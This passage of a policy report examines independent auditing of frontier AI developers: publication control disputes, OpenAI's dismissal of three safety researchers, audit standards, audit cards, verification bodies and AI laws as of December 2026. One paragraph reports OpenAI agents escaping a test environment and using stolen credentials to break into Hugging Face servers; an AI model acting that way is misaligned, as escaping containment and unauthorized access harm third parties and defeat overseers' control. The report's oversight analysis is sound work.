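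Publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a secondary account, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators.

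The companies' fear is reasonable, since their training details are valuable to competitors. But as another person told Reuters, the information a company considers most secret can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. If the company decides what to withhold, it can remove embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets, and readers can't tell which it removed.

#### Three dismissals at OpenAI

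Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026), Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.

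In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also feared that the company's description of their dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

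OpenAI disputes this. It first said the researchers had broken its rules for handling sensitive information, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9 it said an investigation had confirmed a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, and it may have good reasons to keep that private. An employee can break a sensible confidentiality rule while helping a legitimate investigation. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a person whose job included talking to the evaluator lost that job over how he did it. Other employees could reasonably decide to tell METR less, whatever the company intended. A written agreement on what staff may share, settled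 before an investigation starts, would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the basic objection to these promises in its title and asks how to make sure evaluation results are useful. An evaluator could spend six months in a developer's offices and learn little about a capability claim, perhaps because the tests were too easy or the company chose which records to show. Access produces evidence only when the evaluator uses it to run a test that could have contradicted the claim, and then reports the result.

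Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best of current practice, as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, with audits that cover the whole organization. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to change their conclusion.

Current audits are far from that standard. METR said that in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. To do better, auditors would need proof that they had tested the same model the company uses and that nobody had removed records before they arrived. The secure enclaves described earlier could help verify the model, but they can't show whether bad results are missing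 from the records.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when a company releases a new model. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Several of them have the kind of interest they want auditors to disclose, though that doesn't make their proposals wrong. They work for organizations that audit or evaluate AI, including AVERI, METR and Apollo, and these employers might benefit from more auditing.

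#### Audit cards

An audit card is a less demanding remedy, because it only requires testers to describe the circumstances of a test. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues list six things to report: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

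The reports scored an average of 1.25 for what the auditors tested, but 0.35 for access and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing about integrity, including all seven from Apollo, METR and AISI, whose independence was supposed to make them more trustworthy than the developers. The scores measure what a report discloses, not how good the test was, and testers could fill most of the gaps by adding a paragraph to the report.

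#### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization (IVO) would be a licensed body that checks AI systems against set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a system of such bodies could prevent a developer from choosing its own judge:

1. A designation body licenses each organization for particular kinds of work.
2. Developers pay compulsory fees into a fund, and the fund's administrator assigns and pays the evaluator.
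3. The evaluator records its questions, methods and information needs before testing begins.
4. If the developer refuses to share something, an arbitrator decides.
5. The evaluator reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess, and publishes a summary.

They would also allow "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Otherwise a developer could get a clean report by withholding records that might have produced a bad one. Their paper quotes a Virginia study, which says an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show amounts to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

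The plan deals with money, access and publication together, but it needs a fund administrator, arbitrators and certifying bodies, most of which don't exist yet. It also can't work without agreed methods, because even a licensed evaluator with no conflicts of interest has to decide whether a high virology score shows danger.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no major AI law requires a developer to prove a general claim about what its model can do. These laws mostly cover catastrophic risk, and claims about coding or office work fall under the advertising and securities rules discussed earlier.

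| Law or policy | Status in December 2026 | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | The European Commission can test a model or appoint experts to do so |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not invite any |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None required |
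| Illinois' SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US federal framework | Voluntary | Government access before release |

The EU has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for "systemic" risks and document the results. The European Commission can demand access to the model itself if the documents aren't enough to show whether a developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers should also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

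These rules can require a developer to justify a claim that its model is safe enough to sell in Europe, but they don't require it to justify what a launch post said about the model's coding ability.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state has to show that a statement about that risk was false before it can punish the developer, whereas NTIA's proposal would require developers to prove their claims. New York's law is similar to California's but requires faster reporting of safety incidents.

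Illinois comes closest to requiring an outside check. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law doesn't specify who decides whether they are. Leading companies release a model about every two months, so an annual audit would cover about six releases. California passed a licensing scheme for verification organizations in September, but developers don't have to use them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months.

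The federal framework is the hardest to judge because the government has kept it secret. A June executive order called for developers to give officials voluntary access to their top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The administration was still refusing in early November (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Officials may be checking developers' claims thoroughly, but the public can't learn from the framework which claims they check or what result would delay a release.

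### Objections to more outside testing

Wider access creates security risks, because a spy could bribe or hack anyone who can use a model without safeguards or read how a company trained it. Kalkar and colleagues propose background checks, controlled rooms where evaluators can't copy material, and revoking the license of anyone who leaks. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. They are easiest to justify for a few evaluators who need deep access, while others can test the public product.

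Testing can also delay a release. The 20 business days in the EU's code are about half the usual time between a leading company's releases. Evaluators can save time by examining things that change slowly, such as security and decision-making, between launches. They can also start testing an unfinished version of the model, but the results may not apply to the finished one, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. Publishing the outside evaluators' results a month after launch may be enough for an ordinary product, but not for a dangerous model with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall.

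Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate, two basic audits a year would come to at most about $1.2 million, less than the cost of five repeat runs of ARC-AGI-3 on one model. Smaller developers would need lower fees. The shortage of qualified evaluators, many of whom work for the developers, may be a bigger constraint.

That overlap has led to complaints about ideology as well as money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long warned about AI risk. Evaluators who already believe that AI is dangerous might accept a weak claim of danger too easily, and the developer also gains from the publicity. Having an opinion doesn't disqualify a tester, but it is a good reason to set the threshold before the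 test and to let people with different views see the results.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry organization, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to test models before release. It could set common testing methods and stop companies from choosing the easiest evaluator. But it would still depend on the companies it tests if they controlled its budget or appointed its leaders.

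Government testers avoid that problem but have interests of their own. A government may want its national companies to succeed, want a model for its armed forces, or be in a dispute with the developer, as the US government was with Anthropic. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three senior officials there, and a White House official mentions coordination problems in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Better coordination may be a good reason for the move, but the move would also bring the testers closer to politicians who may want a particular result.

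Most other governments couldn't easily fill the gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker at evaluating and verifying AI than at setting up institutions to govern it. Several testers with different funders would therefore be safer than one official body, as long as they can publish when they disagree. If AISI, METR and a company's own staff all get the same result, conflicts of interest could explain it only if they biased all three in the same direction.
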